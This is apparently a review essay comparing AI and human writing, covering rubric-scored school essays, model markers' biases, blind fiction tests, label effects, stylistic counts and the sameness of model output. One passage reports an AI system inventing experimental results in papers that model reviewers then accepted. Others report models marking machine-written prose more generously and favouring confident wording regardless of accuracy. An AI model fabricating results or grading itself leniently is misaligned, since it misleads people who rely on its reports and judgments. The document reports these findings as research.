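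The figure missing from the table, the human assessors' mark for GPT-4.1's essays, would settle the matter. It can't be worked out from the other three because GPT-4.1 may mark its own prose more generously than a student's. The human assessors gave full marks less often than GPT-4.1 did. One gave 27 to seven of the 764 students and the other to two, and they never both gave it to the same essay. They might well have found fault with some of the nineteen model essays that received full marks.

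Karjus and colleagues warn against reading the scores as a direct comparison of ability. GPT-4.1's instructions included the rubric, rewritten as advice. The students could have read the same public criteria beforehand, but they wrote under time pressure, and a few didn't take the trial exam seriously and handed in a title or a poem. A few such entries cannot explain an average gap of nearly nine points. The scores are best read as evidence that GPT-4.1 was much better than the typical Estonian school-leaver at producing what this rubric asks for, though the margin will remain uncertain until people mark its essays.

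A score this close to the maximum also leaves little room to measure progress. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a later model that wrote far better could score only a twentieth of a point higher. The data science study tested a model from 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored between 84% and 87% on each of five projects. But another Claude model marked the projects, and the study gives no student scores for comparison.

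### What a Korean rubric rewarded

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examines where the points in a total score come from. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays on 16 criteria. School students wrote six of the essays, and four models (GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1) wrote six each. The school students' essays averaged 53.44 out of 100, and the models' essays averaged 71.79. Each of the three undergraduates gave every model a higher average score than the school students.

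| Criterion | Maximum | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 |
| Register suited to an essay | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 |
| Complete structure | 5 | 2.11 | 4.58 |
| Sufficient evidence | 5 | 1.89 | 3.94 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 |
| Creative wording | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 |

Spelling and register account for 8.19 points of the models' 18.35-point lead, or 44.7%. Every reader gave every model essay full marks for spelling. Without these two criteria, the models still lead, but by less, with 67% of the remaining points compared with the students' 55%. The models also did better on the substance of the argument, as judged by how they used relevant evidence, developed it and dealt with counterarguments.

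The students did better on creativity and natural phrasing, but the readers disagreed about these. Park and Han measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical scores and values near 0 mean almost no agreement. The three-reader average reached 0.82 for the total, but only 0.41 for creative content, 0.36 for creative wording and 0.23 for natural phrasing. One reader found every model's phrasing more natural than the students', and another found the opposite. The scoring of creative content was also crude, with 10 points for "yes" and 0 for "no". The study is therefore poor evidence that the students were more creative, though it is good evidence that the models spelled better than these students.

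The readers' guesses about who wrote each essay may also have affected their scores, since a reader who thinks an essay is machine-written may be reluctant to call it creative. In an earlier round they had learned which essays were machine-written, and they helped design the rubric after discussing what gave those essays away. They scored the 30 essays without being shown who wrote them, but they had to record a guess for each one.

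The gap shrank as the students got older, from 24.75 points at elementary level to 21.67 at middle school and 8.63 at high school, mostly because the older students wrote better. Each level had only two student essays, so the exact figures mean little. If a model spells better than a typical elementary-school pupil, even when told to write like one, that is very weak evidence of how it compares with adults.

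### What a rubric can miss

Rubrics work best for features that a marker can count or check, such as spelling mistakes, paragraphs, a thesis and a conclusion. A high score is good evidence that a text has these features, which many human texts lack, but weaker evidence that the writer had anything to say. The Estonian rubric gives full marks for a conclusion that answers the question raised in the introduction and restates the main points in new words. A writer can do that whether or not the points were worth making. The rubric does mark down a self-evident thesis, but a thesis can be dull without being self-evident.

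Voice is even harder to assess with a rubric that scores one text at a time. The Estonian rubric requires distinctive and rich word choice for full marks on vocabulary. GPT-4.1 gave full marks for this to all 20 of its own essays, which it had written from a single set of instructions. Because it marked each essay separately, it could not compare them to see whether they all sounded alike. A human examiner who read the same phrase in twenty essays would soon stop finding it distinctive, but the rubric has no place to record that.

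### Models as markers

Language models are cheap to use as markers, but they can be too generous or too harsh. GPT-4.1 marked the Estonian twelfth-graders over four points higher than people did, while Gemini 1.5 Pro marked ninth-graders 3.66 points lower. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports moderate to high agreement with people on overall scores, but finds that models often mark grammar and conventions more harshly than people do. If a marker is equally harsh or generous to everyone, the error cancels out when comparing students with models, but a preference for machine prose would bias the comparison in the models' favour.

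Good evidence for such a preference comes from the marking of scientific papers. In the current version of *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 papers that people had submitted to a leading machine-learning conference and had a system built on two DeepSeek models write a paper on each of the same topics. Three models from 2026 then scored both sets on a ten-point scale.

| Reviewer | Human papers | Machine papers | Human papers accepted | Machine papers accepted |
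|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

To check whether the machine papers were actually better, Li and colleagues gave the 15 pairs with the widest gaps to people with graduate training in computer science, without telling them who wrote what. These readers preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the machine paper in 33.3%, so experts often did not share the models' strongest preferences. The result does not show that people prefer human papers in general, because these were the pairs where a marking error was most likely.

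A second test better isolates the effect of polish. A model reworded human papers paragraph by paragraph without changing the content. After it reworded 40% of the text, papers that had averaged 5.69 rose to 5.94, just short of the 6 needed for acceptance, so the reviewing models were giving extra credit for wording. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found the reverse effect in student essays, where two open models gave informal or non-native English lower marks than people did. Wording affected marks much less in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong.

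It is less clear that models favour text by other models from the same developer. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) compared model and human marks on proofs from a mathematics olympiad. OpenAI's o4-mini clearly favoured solutions by OpenAI models, but OpenAI's o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer points. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 also favoured them, by 8.1%. In the study of scientific papers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini favoured text by DeepSeek models. A general preference for machine-written prose would explain that better than a preference for their own developers' models.

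Such a bias would have to be about ten times larger than the one in *LLM-REVAL* to explain all of GPT-4.1's lead in Estonia. The largest gap between human and machine papers in *LLM-REVAL* was a third of a point out of ten, while GPT-4.1's lead was almost a third of the whole scale. The comparison is rough, because essays are not research papers and a model may be more biased when it marks its own work than when it marks work it didn't write.

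### Whether the markers checked the facts

The machine papers in *LLM-REVAL* reported experiments that never took place. Running them would have cost too much, so the system made up plausible results. The researchers capped the reported improvements so they would not look better than those in the human papers. GPT-5.5 still accepted 56% of these machine papers. A human reviewer who saw only the paper might have done the same, since invented results look like real ones.

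The marks that students and models received are not much better as a test of truth. In Park and Han's rubric, three criteria cover whether the evidence is appropriate, sufficient and deep, but none covers whether it is true, so an invented statistic could raise an essay's score. The Estonian rubric for twelfth-graders mentions factual errors only in the two lowest levels of argumentation, one of its nine criteria. An essay full of false claims would lose at most 3 of 27 points under that criterion. The teachers in Herbold and colleagues' study rated content as well as language, but there is little to fact-check in an essay on a question such as whether schools should teach cooperation.

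Markers were best placed to catch errors in the Reading exams, because they knew psychology. The exams did not require a reference list, so Scarfe and colleagues told GPT-4 to mention academic literature without listing its references, and deleted any list it produced. A marker checking whether a study existed therefore had only its mention in the text to work from. Some markers still reported answers that seemed to cite non-existent work. But the study reports grades, not a count of errors, so we can't tell from it whether the high-scoring answers were also the accurate ones.

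Markers can check facts separately from the quality of the writing. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025), two science teachers gave students' essays one mark for accuracy of information and others for organisation and for spelling and grammar. That study compared students who had used a model with those who had used a search engine, so it doesn't show how a model's own essays would do. *Can I Do Better Than AI* describes a medical literature review by ChatGPT-4o in which all 42 references were correct, although parts of the discussion were shallow. That is encouraging, but it is one essay, and a sentence can cite a real reference and still be inaccurate.

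*More polished, not necessarily more learned* (Tärning, Tjøstheim and Wallin, 2025), a study from Lund University, comes closest to comparing polish with content. In it, 118 computer science students chose whether to write a report alone, write it and have a model revise it, or start from a model's draft. Classmates then rated the reports from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was written. Reports that began as a model's draft scored 0.55 higher than unaided ones for being well written. They scored 0.14 lower for using concepts correctly and 0.21 lower for the author's apparent competence, but both of these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

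First-year students may not notice when a classmate misuses a concept, so these ratings are a poor measure of accuracy. But the students also sat a supervised exam on the same concepts, and Tärning and colleagues found no notable difference between the groups there either. Because the students chose their own method, the weaker ones may have been more willing to let a model write the draft. Whatever the reason, the reports that looked best written did not come from students who knew more, so a reader could not use the apparent quality of the writing to judge what its author knew.

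## Blind comparisons by ordinary readers and trained writers

Examiners mark essays against a list of criteria, but most people who read a story simply like it or don't. To test this kind of judgment, researchers have shown people stories, poems and short literary passages, some by human authors and some by models, and asked which are better. Fiction suits such tests because it contains few facts to get wrong, so readers are mostly judging craft. Ordinary readers usually prefer the machine text by a small margin. Trained readers mostly preferred the human text until Chakrabarty and colleagues trained models further on the works of one author at a time.

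### Ordinary readers

In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) tested how much readers like ChatGPT's fiction and how far their opinion depends on who they think wrote it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told some readers that a person had written their story and others that ChatGPT had, and some of these labels were false.

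Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than human-written stories, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). They also gave higher ratings when they thought the author was human, by about 3% for ChatGPT's stories. If the two effects add up, ChatGPT's stories would still be rated slightly higher with every story correctly labelled.

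With 1,682 readers, the averages for these six stories are precise, but six stories is a small sample. One dull story among the three by humans could lower the human average, however many people read it. The result also depends on how good the three human authors were, and a different three might have won.

In two further experiments, 905 adults each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed which was which. About 40% guessed right in one experiment and 52% in the other. Random guessing would give about 50%, so many readers in the experiment with the lower score may have noticed a difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), Weisberg says people underestimate AI because they assume creative writing needs emotional understanding and lived experience. A reader who assumes this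 and prefers ChatGPT's story will naturally guess that a person wrote it. Readers who said they knew AI systems well guessed better than others, but those who said they knew fiction well did not.

A quiz that the New York Times published in March 2026 drew far more people. In each of five pairs, readers chose between a human passage and one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who cite the quiz as support for their own findings, report that more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the machine text. The lead is narrow and comes from only five pairs and from people who chose to take a quiz about AI. The design also helped Claude, which rewrote existing human passages. A human writer had already decided what happens, which details to include and where to stop. The quiz is therefore better evidence of whether readers like Claude's sentences than of whether Claude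 can compose a story.

The story about the demon at the bus stop came from a smaller test of this kind. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words each on his blog, some by award-winning authors and some by AI, and asked visitors to rate each one and guess whether AI wrote it. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that visitors could not reliably tell the two apart and preferred the AI stories. Visitors to a fantasy novelist's blog presumably read a lot of fantasy, so knowing a genre well does not seem to stop people from liking AI stories in that genre.

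Older research on poetry is less consistent. In 2024 Porter and Machery found that lay readers preferred AI poems to poems by canonical authors, including Shakespeare. Several earlier studies had found the opposite. In one, by Köbis and Mossink, readers rated the AI poems lower whether or not they knew a program had written them. They could pick out the AI poems when the researchers selected them at random, but not when a person had chosen the best one, so a study that uses hand-picked machine texts is partly a test of the picker's taste.

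Language professionals can also fail to spot machine-written fiction. Farrell (2026) asked 69 professional translators to distinguish AI short stories in Italian from one by a human author, and nearly as many got the answer exactly backwards as got it right. But the test was small, and because it included only one human story, the result may depend heavily on that story.

### How labels change the verdict

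Between March 2023 and June 2024, researchers ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 participants on how an AI label affects people's judgments of creative writing. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that readers who believed AI was involved found the work less authentic and enjoyed it less, even when the text was identical. Changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human, or presenting the text as a collaboration did not reliably reduce the effect. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes a study in which the AI label lowered ratings even for stories written by people.

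Language models seem to share people's bias towards human authors. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) compared prose by the French writer Raymond Queneau with prose by GPT-4, first without labels, then with correct labels, then with the labels swapped. Both people and models favoured text labelled as human-written. A model that marks essays may therefore be influenced by its guess about who wrote them.

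*Know Your Author* (2026), a smaller study with about 250 readers, found no clear effect from labeling stories as human or AI. The average ratings were 4.72 for stories labeled human, 4.52 for those labeled AI and 4.37 for those with no label. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, but a study with so few readers could also miss a real effect. The gap between the human and AI labels is about 4%, slightly more than the 3% in the Villanova study, so the two results hardly conflict.

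It is less clear whether a human label raises a text's rating or an AI label lowers it. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, compared persuasive writing by GPT-4 and human experts and argued that the human label raises ratings. The ratings in *Know Your Author* also suggest this, since stories with an AI label were rated no lower than stories with no label, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence.

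People also do not always act on their stated dislike of machine writing. Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Readers rated the AI-labelled story lower, but they spent as long reading it and offered as much money and work to read the rest. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

However, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, Holloway mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI writing sold less than human-written ones. The prose may not be the reason, since someone who lets a model write a book may also spend less on the cover, editing and advertising.

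Even in a blind test, a confident guess about the source may affect a reader's judgment as much as a label would. This is a particular problem with trained readers, who may be better at recognising patterns common in machine prose.

### Trained writers and fine-tuned models

Chakrabarty and colleagues set a harder task than writing a story on a theme. For each of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, three of their 28 trained writers imitated the author's voice in up to 450 words. The writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of a real passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

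The 28 writers then judged pairs of excerpts, though never their own, and the 516 general readers judged the same pairs. Both groups chose which excerpt was better written. For a separate question, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its style. The two groups made 10,920 judgments in all, including those on a second set of machine excerpts by fine-tuned models.

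| Machine text and question | Odds ratio, trained writers | Machine chosen, out of 100 | Odds ratio, general readers | Machine chosen, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, better written | 0.13 | 27 | 1.82 | 57 |
| Prompted, closer in style | 0.16 | 29 | 1.06 | 51 |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 1.87 | 58 | 5.42 | 70 |
| Fine-tuned, closer in style | 8.16 | 74 | 16.65 | 80 |

The study gives the percentages for the fine-tuned models, and the same conversion produces those for the prompted models. Trained writers chose the human excerpt between two and a half and three times as often as the prompted model's, a smaller difference than the study's phrase "six- to eight-fold preferences" suggests. They still clearly rejected prose that general readers slightly preferred.

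To fine-tune the models, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the original passages. They left the passages that the human writers had worked from out of the training data, and checked that the new excerpts did not copy sentences from the books. The median cost, including generating 100,000 words, was $81 per author.

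Once the models had this training, trained writers also preferred their text, though the preference on quality was modest. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to choosing the machine excerpt between 52 and 63 times in 100. The estimate rests on only 30 machine excerpts, one per author, and 270 judgments by trained writers. The fine-tuned models came out ahead on quality for 28 of the 30 authors in the study, but that count also includes general readers, who supplied 21 of every 24 judgments.

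The lead on style was much larger, which is unsurprising. A model trained on everything an author has published has an advantage in imitating that author over a person with 20 samples, even if that person has read some of the books.

#### Clichés and recognisable machine prose

Clichés partly explain why trained writers judged prompted and fine-tuned models differently. Pangram, a program that detects machine text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. When the machine text came from a prompted model, trained writers were much less likely to choose an excerpt with a high detection score. General readers did not penalise detectable text. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated how much of the trained writers' penalty came from three measured features of the prose. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of it, and the three features together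 for about a quarter. After fine-tuning, the share due to clichés fell to 1.3%, too little to distinguish from zero.

These figures leave about three-quarters of the penalty unexplained. Pangram separated the human texts from the prompted ones almost perfectly, so a high score meant little more than that a model had written the excerpt. The link between detection and dislike therefore mostly reflects trained writers' preference for the human texts.

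The writers may have had that preference because they disliked the prompted models' prose itself, or because they recognised it as machine-written and marked it down for that. Fine-tuning would remove both problems at once, so the study can't separate them. If recognition lowered the scores much, the prompted models' writing is better than those scores suggest.

#### Agreement among readers

Trained writers agreed with one another far more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, trained writers scored 0.41 on the quality of the prompted excerpts and general readers scored 0.08. A score of 0.08 means that two general readers comparing the same pair would choose the same excerpt about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. General readers' preference for the machine text is therefore a slight overall tendency among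 people with very different tastes, and it predicts little about what any one of them will like.

Some participants may also have read carelessly. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but most people need more than three minutes to read two full-length excerpts properly. However, they asked for a written reason for each choice, which should have discouraged pure guessing.

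After the model was fine-tuned, agreement among trained writers on quality rose to 0.67. They preferred the machine excerpt only 58 times in 100, so they were not agreeing by always choosing the machine. Because they mostly agreed on which excerpt in a pair was better, their slight preference for the model's writing is hard to attribute to confusion or poor taste.

#### How far the result extends

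The human writers wrote in someone else's voice and from an outline that wasn't their own, which may not bring out their best work. The excerpts were also short. Chakrabarty and colleagues say the models they tested could not keep a narrative coherent over thousands of words without human help, so the result does not extend to novels.

The result also needs to be repeated with other people. The same 28 writers produced the human excerpts and served as the expert judges. A January 2026 paper reports on those 28 writers too, so it is not an independent replication. The New York Times quiz supports only the weaker finding that general readers slightly prefer the writing of prompted models. The outside support that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite for the fine-tuned models is a New Yorker article in which accomplished novelists struggled to tell such imitations from human writing.

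### Why trained and lay readers disagree

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) suggest in *The Reader is the Metric* that trained and lay readers disagree because they value different things in a text. They collected five datasets that earlier researchers had published, with a total of 1,471 stories and synopses rated by 101 readers. For each text they computed 17 features, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, shifts in emotion and how predictable the wording was.

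They then built a separate statistical model of each reader's taste. They trained it on pairs of texts that the reader had rated differently, to predict the reader's favourite from the differences between the texts' features. The features that contributed most to these predictions became the reader's profile. The researchers then looked for groups of readers with similar profiles.

The researchers found two groups of readers. Surface-focused readers, mostly lay people, gave most weight to readability, sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary. Holistic readers, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, expressive style and the way emotion changes over a story. On this account, a lay reader could enjoy the demon story for its rich vocabulary and a critic could reject it because its images don't develop a theme, without either of them misreading it.

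This explanation is plausible, but within each of the five sets, all the readers had the same background, so no lay reader judged the same texts as an expert. Business students rated film synopses, for example, while one group of critics rated stories from The New Yorker alongside machine stories based on the same plots. A feature can influence ratings only if it varies from text to text, so some of the difference between the profiles may come from the texts rather than the readers. The weights also don't show whether a reader wants more or less of a feature, such as longer or shorter sentences.

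The study of 28 trained writers avoids the first problem, because ordinary readers and trained writers judged the same excerpts and still disagreed. Their disagreement is therefore fairly well established, at least for prompted models from 2024, although its causes are uncertain.

Marco and colleagues also set out who judged whom in six earlier studies:

| Machine writer | Human writers | Judges | Result |
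|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | Average writers | Average readers | Machine ahead |
| Large language model | Leading writers | Average readers | Machine ahead |
| Large language model | Writing students | Writing students | About equal |
| Large language model | Average writers | A language model | Equal |
| Large language model | Professional writers | Literary experts | Humans ahead |
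| Large language model | Professional writers | Literary experts | Humans ahead |

The second row is Porter and Machery's poetry study. The third is a study by Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, in which the best commercial models matched or beat the students in fluency and coherence, but the students were better at creativity and subtle humour. That study compared 60 machine stories with only five human ones.

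The last two rows describe stricter tests. In one, six literary experts judged synopses of imaginary films, 60 by the novelist Patricio Pron and 120 by GPT-4, without knowing who had written which. The other compared 12 stories from The New Yorker with 36 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Professors of creative writing, literary agents and trained authors answered 14 yes-or-no questions about the creativity of each story, and they gave far more favorable answers for the human stories.

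Average readers favored language models' writing over that of both ordinary people and famous poets. Literary experts favored the human writing in both comparisons they judged, but all of it was by professional writers, so a higher standard of human writing, and not just the change of judges, could account for part of the difference.

### Comparisons with ordinary writers

None of the six studies had experts compare machine fiction with the work of average writers. That comparison would be the most useful for deciding whether models write better than the median adult by a demanding standard. The nearest substitute is the research on school essays, in which teachers rated models above students, but the teachers scored with a rubric, which is a different standard from a novelist's judgment.

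The first study in the table is the most direct test with lay judges. Average writers produced 61 film synopses, and BART-large, a small model with extra training, produced another 61. Sixty-eight business students rated the synopses on creativity, readability, relevance, attractiveness and ease of understanding, and put the model above the average human writer. BART-large is far weaker than any current chatbot, so its success suggests that the human synopses were poor or that synopses are easy to imitate. A modern model would be unlikely to do worse at the same task.

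If expert judges prefer a model's writing to that of trained writers, they would very probably prefer it to the median adult's too. Even the prompted models won about 27 in 100 comparisons with the trained writers, and a typical adult would presumably have won fewer.

The inference is less secure with lay judges, because nobody has shown that they prefer the trained writers to ordinary ones. Someone who finds literary prose slow might like an amateur's plain story better than a careful imitation of William Faulkner. That reader could prefer a model's story to the imitation and still like the amateur's story best. The BART-large result counts against this, but it comes from a single study of one short form.

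Studies of people who write with AI help give indirect evidence about ordinary writers. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) recruited writers online and let some of them see story ideas from a model. Evaluators rated the stories of writers with access to up to five ideas as better written than those of unaided writers, by 0.37 points, and as more enjoyable by about the same amount. People wrote these stories themselves, so the study shows that the model's ideas helped them but gives little evidence about how the model's prose compares with theirs.

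*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2026) found that leaving too much of the work to AI can make stories less interesting. Participants wrote a story without AI on the first day and with AI on the second. Among those who merely confirmed the model's planning, the average interest rating fell from 4.96 to 4.72. Ratings did not fall this way in the groups that took a more active part in planning. The drop is small and barely statistically significant, but it suggests that a model may be no better than ordinary writers at planning a story, even if its sentences are smoother.

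All of these comparisons tested models older than today's. The experts who rejected machine stories mostly read GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 or the 2024 models in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study. The newest model named in any of the tests is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and only the New York Times quiz used it. The model's 54% is no higher than the 57% that general readers gave the 2024 models, but the two tests used different passages and readers, so this doesn't show that progress has stopped.

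Newer models may already satisfy trained readers without fine-tuning. These readers preferred GPT-4o's prose once it had the right training, so their dislike of its prompted writing did not reflect a fixed limit of the technology. But developers train general-purpose models to please a wide range of users, and general readers already liked the prose that trained writers rejected. Unless developers also reward what trained readers value, those readers might not like the writing of more capable models much better.

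## Measurements of the texts themselves

How readers judge prose depends partly on their taste and training. Researchers can avoid this by counting features of the texts, but they can't tell from a count whether the writing is good.

### Grammar and vocabulary

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024), the Carnegie Mellon study that Johndrow described, is the most detailed comparison of this kind. The researchers collected thousands of English texts, including news articles, fiction, academic papers and television scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first passage and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared each continuation with the human author's second passage, so topic and genre were roughly the same for both.

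They counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had compiled for comparing kinds of English. GPT-4o differed greatly from people on several of them:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "She left, slamming the door." | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he lied is obvious." | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
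| Passive with no agent | "The window was broken." | about half |

Participial clauses and nominalisations pack more information into a sentence, so using them often makes prose dense and heavy with nouns. The instruction-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 also used them often, but the base versions used most linguistic features at close to human rates. Larger models were no closer to human rates than smaller ones.

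GPT-4o also used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers did, and "tapestry", which appeared in 23% of its passages, 155 times as often. These words are unremarkable in a novel but odd in a news report, and dense prose suits an academic abstract much better than television dialogue. Reinhart and colleagues see this failure to adapt to genre as the main fault.

The human texts in this study were largely published or broadcast work, so the counts don't show how models differ from the median adult. The models date from 2024, but newer ones seem to have the same dense style. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) cites newer research in which leading models from different companies share this style, which people find harder to read.

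### How predictable the words are

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can also use one to measure how predictable an existing text is. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) did this with 28 models and two collections of short fiction, one from The New Yorker and the other from workshops for skilled writers.

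Each model read the beginning of a story and wrote a next sentence of the same length as the author's. Sui took the probability p that the model gave to each word or word fragment in its own sentence and in the author's, and averaged −log p over each sentence. This average, one of Sui's measures of uncertainty, is higher when the words are less probable. For example, if a model gives each word of its own sentence a probability of 1 in 4, and the author's sentence scores twice as high, the author's words typically had a probability of 1 in 16.

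The human sentences scored between 2 and 3.9 times as high as the models' sentences, depending on the model. For base models the ratio was always a little over 2. Instruction training usually raised it, most of all in a small version of Google's Gemma 3, from 2.2 to 3.9. The ratio hardly changed in Mistral Small or Llama 3.1, so a large increase is avoidable.

Part of the gap comes from the method. A model picks words it rates as probable, so it tends to rate its own sentences as more predictable than anyone else's. Sui tried to correct for this by subtracting how predictable each sentence was without the preceding story. A gap remained, and it was about a quarter wider for creative writing than for essays or news. The correction may be incomplete, because the model chose its words based on the preceding story. The increase after instruction training is better evidence, since the same bias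 applies when base models score their own sentences.

The link between predictability and quality is very weak. Sui scored the passages with a program trained on expert preferences and found that less predictable ones tended to score higher. The average correlations were between 0.07 and 0.11 in size, where 1 is a perfect relationship. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in scores. Sui calls the relationship strong in the conclusion, but these figures show only that its direction was fairly consistent across models.

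Bad writing can also be unpredictable, since spelling mistakes and randomly chosen words are improbable. The median adult's writing might therefore score high on uncertainty because of its flaws, and Sui compared the models only with skilled writers.

### Sameness across many texts

A single predictable story may still be pleasant to read, but the predictability is easier to see when someone makes the same request many times. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put each of 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times per model. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

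Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this study has no human comparison. Any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Even answers with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, so a high score doesn't prove that two answers express the same idea. But in the original study, 61% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even under a setting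 intended to increase variety, so some excess similarity remains.

People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers made this comparison, but nobody knows what share of people would make it. The researchers tried to find out by collecting answers online, then gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

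*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) includes a useful human comparison, because its human stories came from amateurs on a Reddit writing forum. The researchers took 44 story ideas from the forum and had ten models write stories from them. Judges read a reference story and chose which of two others had the more similar plot. The researchers first used human judges on 100 of these comparisons, then automated methods that agreed with the human judges about 80% of the time.

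When the reference story was by a model and one of the other two was by the same model, the judging program usually picked that one as the closer match, between 80% and 90% of the time for most models. When the reference was by a person, the program picked another human story over a model's only 30.8% of the time. The models' plots therefore resembled the human plots more than the human plots resembled each other. This would happen if the models' plots were close to the average human plot and the human plots varied widely around it.

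This explains how a model's story can beat the median human story even though a thousand of its stories are more alike than a thousand human ones. A conventional plot in clean prose compares well with a typical amateur's attempt, which may have a confused ending or clumsy sentences. Readers in most blind comparisons saw only one or two machine texts, so they had little chance to notice the repetition that an editor would see across hundreds of machine-written submissions. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) notes that the stories in Doshi and Hauser's study also became less varied as a group when writers had help from a model.

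Each of the Reddit stories had at least 100 upvotes, so they were not quite typical amateur work. The pattern may also differ in other genres. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human and 800 machine essays on the same topics. The human essays differed from one another in meaning about as much as the machine essays did (an average distance of 0.825 versus 0.824), but much more in style (0.348 versus 0.089). Much of the variety in meaning in both groups probably comes from the range of topics, so the style figures are more informative.

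Users can reduce the sameness, though it is unclear by how much. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories and asked for something as different as possible, but this helped little. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with metaphors by telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) found that adding an author's biography to the request made the texts less alike, and that machine texts varied more within each genre than human ones. Much of the sameness may therefore come from giving models the same short request.

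Sameness also matters when people use several models to check a claim. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from different companies may give similar answers because they share training data or learned from other models' output. If so, agreement among three models is weaker confirmation than agreement among three people who looked into the question separately.

### Why training produces this style

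Preference training can turn a modest preference among raters into a fixed pattern in a model's writing, because it rewards answers one at a time and usually gives the model no credit for varying its answers to different people. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer a hopeful ending to a bleak one. A group of human writers might still write both, but a model trained only to win these comparisons does best by choosing the hopeful ending every time.

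Sui adds that raters tend to favour familiar-sounding text, and that developers train models to avoid uncertain answers to reduce false statements. Sui also cites research in which the programs that score answers during training gave higher scores to confident wording, even where the model's knowledge was incomplete. That would make a model sound equally sure whether it is right or wrong.

Thennal D K and Hatzel tested one small model, OLMo 3, after each of three stages of training. Its stories were most varied after the first stage, when it learned from example answers, and more alike after preference training. They left out the base model because it couldn't write coherent stories, so making a usable product may require some loss of variety.

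A company can also give its model a competitor's style by training it on the competitor's output. In Desai and colleagues' tests, three strong models classified at least 89% of texts by two recent Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, as written by Anthropic's Claude. This fits Anthropic's reports that Chinese companies trained models on Claude's answers. A detecting model can also default to "Claude" when it can't identify a newer model, but Kimi K3's texts did share some of Claude's traits, such as its dry wit.

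### How well people recognise machine prose

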